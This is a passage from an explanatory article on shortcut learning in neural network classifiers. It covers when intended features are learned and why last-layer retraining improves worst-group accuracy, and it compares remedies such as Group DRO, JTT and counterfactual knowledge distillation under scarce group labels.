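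Yunis found further evidence that a perfect shortcut limits what a network represents. In experiments that forced each successive network to find new features in the digit-and-vehicle images, the middle layers of early networks contained substantially less information about the vehicles than those of later networks.

So a network is most likely to have the intended feature available if pretraining supplied it, or if the training data contain enough exceptions to the shortcut and the feature isn't too hard to learn. If the shortcut is perfect, the intended feature is difficult and there is no pretraining, the network may barely learn the feature. The boundary between these cases is uncertain. Vasudeva and colleagues also used digits that were 99% reliable, but after last-layer retraining their SGD-trained network scored only 60.4% on the worst group, about what features from digits alone can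 achieve. The two teams used different networks and training recipes, so one exception in a hundred may be enough in some conditions and not in others.

Reliance on shortcuts sometimes comes mainly from layers before the last, even in pretrained networks. Refitting only the last layer of ResNet-50 on images with randomised textures raised its share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81%.

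### Why retraining helps

Researchers had reported that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even on data as unbalanced as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that margins explained the improvement. Late in training, the features of all examples in a class can converge on a single point, whose position the majority group would largely determine. The features of new examples would not have converged, so maximising the margin on them might produce a fairer boundary.

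Their experiments didn't support this. The features had not converged within the usual length of training, and the last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

Group balance explained the results much better than margins did. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training. Retraining gave significant gains only when the second set was better balanced than the first. Several methods that seemed to work without balancing had balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that were difficult for the first network. These findings weaken the margin explanation for why retraining works, but they don't show whether large margins led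 the original network to its shortcut.

Besides balanced data, it also helps if the network has not already memorised the exceptions. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 80.7% when they refitted the last layer on a balanced set of images that the network had trained on. The score rose to 89.0% when they left the minority groups out of the first stage of training and used them only to refit the last layer. On CivilComments, the same change raised the score from 58.0% to 66.5%.

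### When exceptions and group labels are scarce

Delzer and Bender tested several remedies under harder conditions, training ResNet-18 from random starting weights on 800 images. The shortcut matched the label in 98% of these images, which left eight in each minority group. The table gives accuracy averaged over the groups with equal weight, so a network that used only the shortcut would score 50%.

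| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

Last-layer retraining helped little, but Delzer and Bender tested it under difficult conditions. They had only 32 images to train the new layer, all taken from the original training set. In three of the four tasks, the network already classified every training image correctly.

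The method in the last column, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters each image until the network's answer changes. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has also changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label, as an example where the shortcut fails. The teacher should be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data. The other methods had no access to that information, so the comparison favours counterfactual knowledge distillation.

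Many methods that train without group labels still need them to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes JTT and last-layer retraining among the methods that need group labels in the validation data. *SAGE* lists JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with these labels and 40.6% without them. The lower figure is no better than that of ordinary training, so JTT's apparent success on CelebA depends on already knowing which groups to protect.

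A few group labels may not be enough to choose training settings reliably. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, each minority group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Group DRO sometimes did better with estimated group labels than with the true ones, probably because the choice of settings was so unreliable. Delzer and Bender estimated the labels by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each answer. This method did not find usable groups on four of their nine datasets.

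Some recent methods use no group labels. One of these, DISC, has a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds, according to *SAGE*. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) uses several sources to propose ways of dividing each class into groups, then tests each division on the model. It reports higher worst-group accuracy on images, text, speech and medical scans.

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups someone has defined, so a network can do well on every combination of bird and background and still rely on a photographer's watermark. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining on medical data can raise worst-group accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to spurious correlations.
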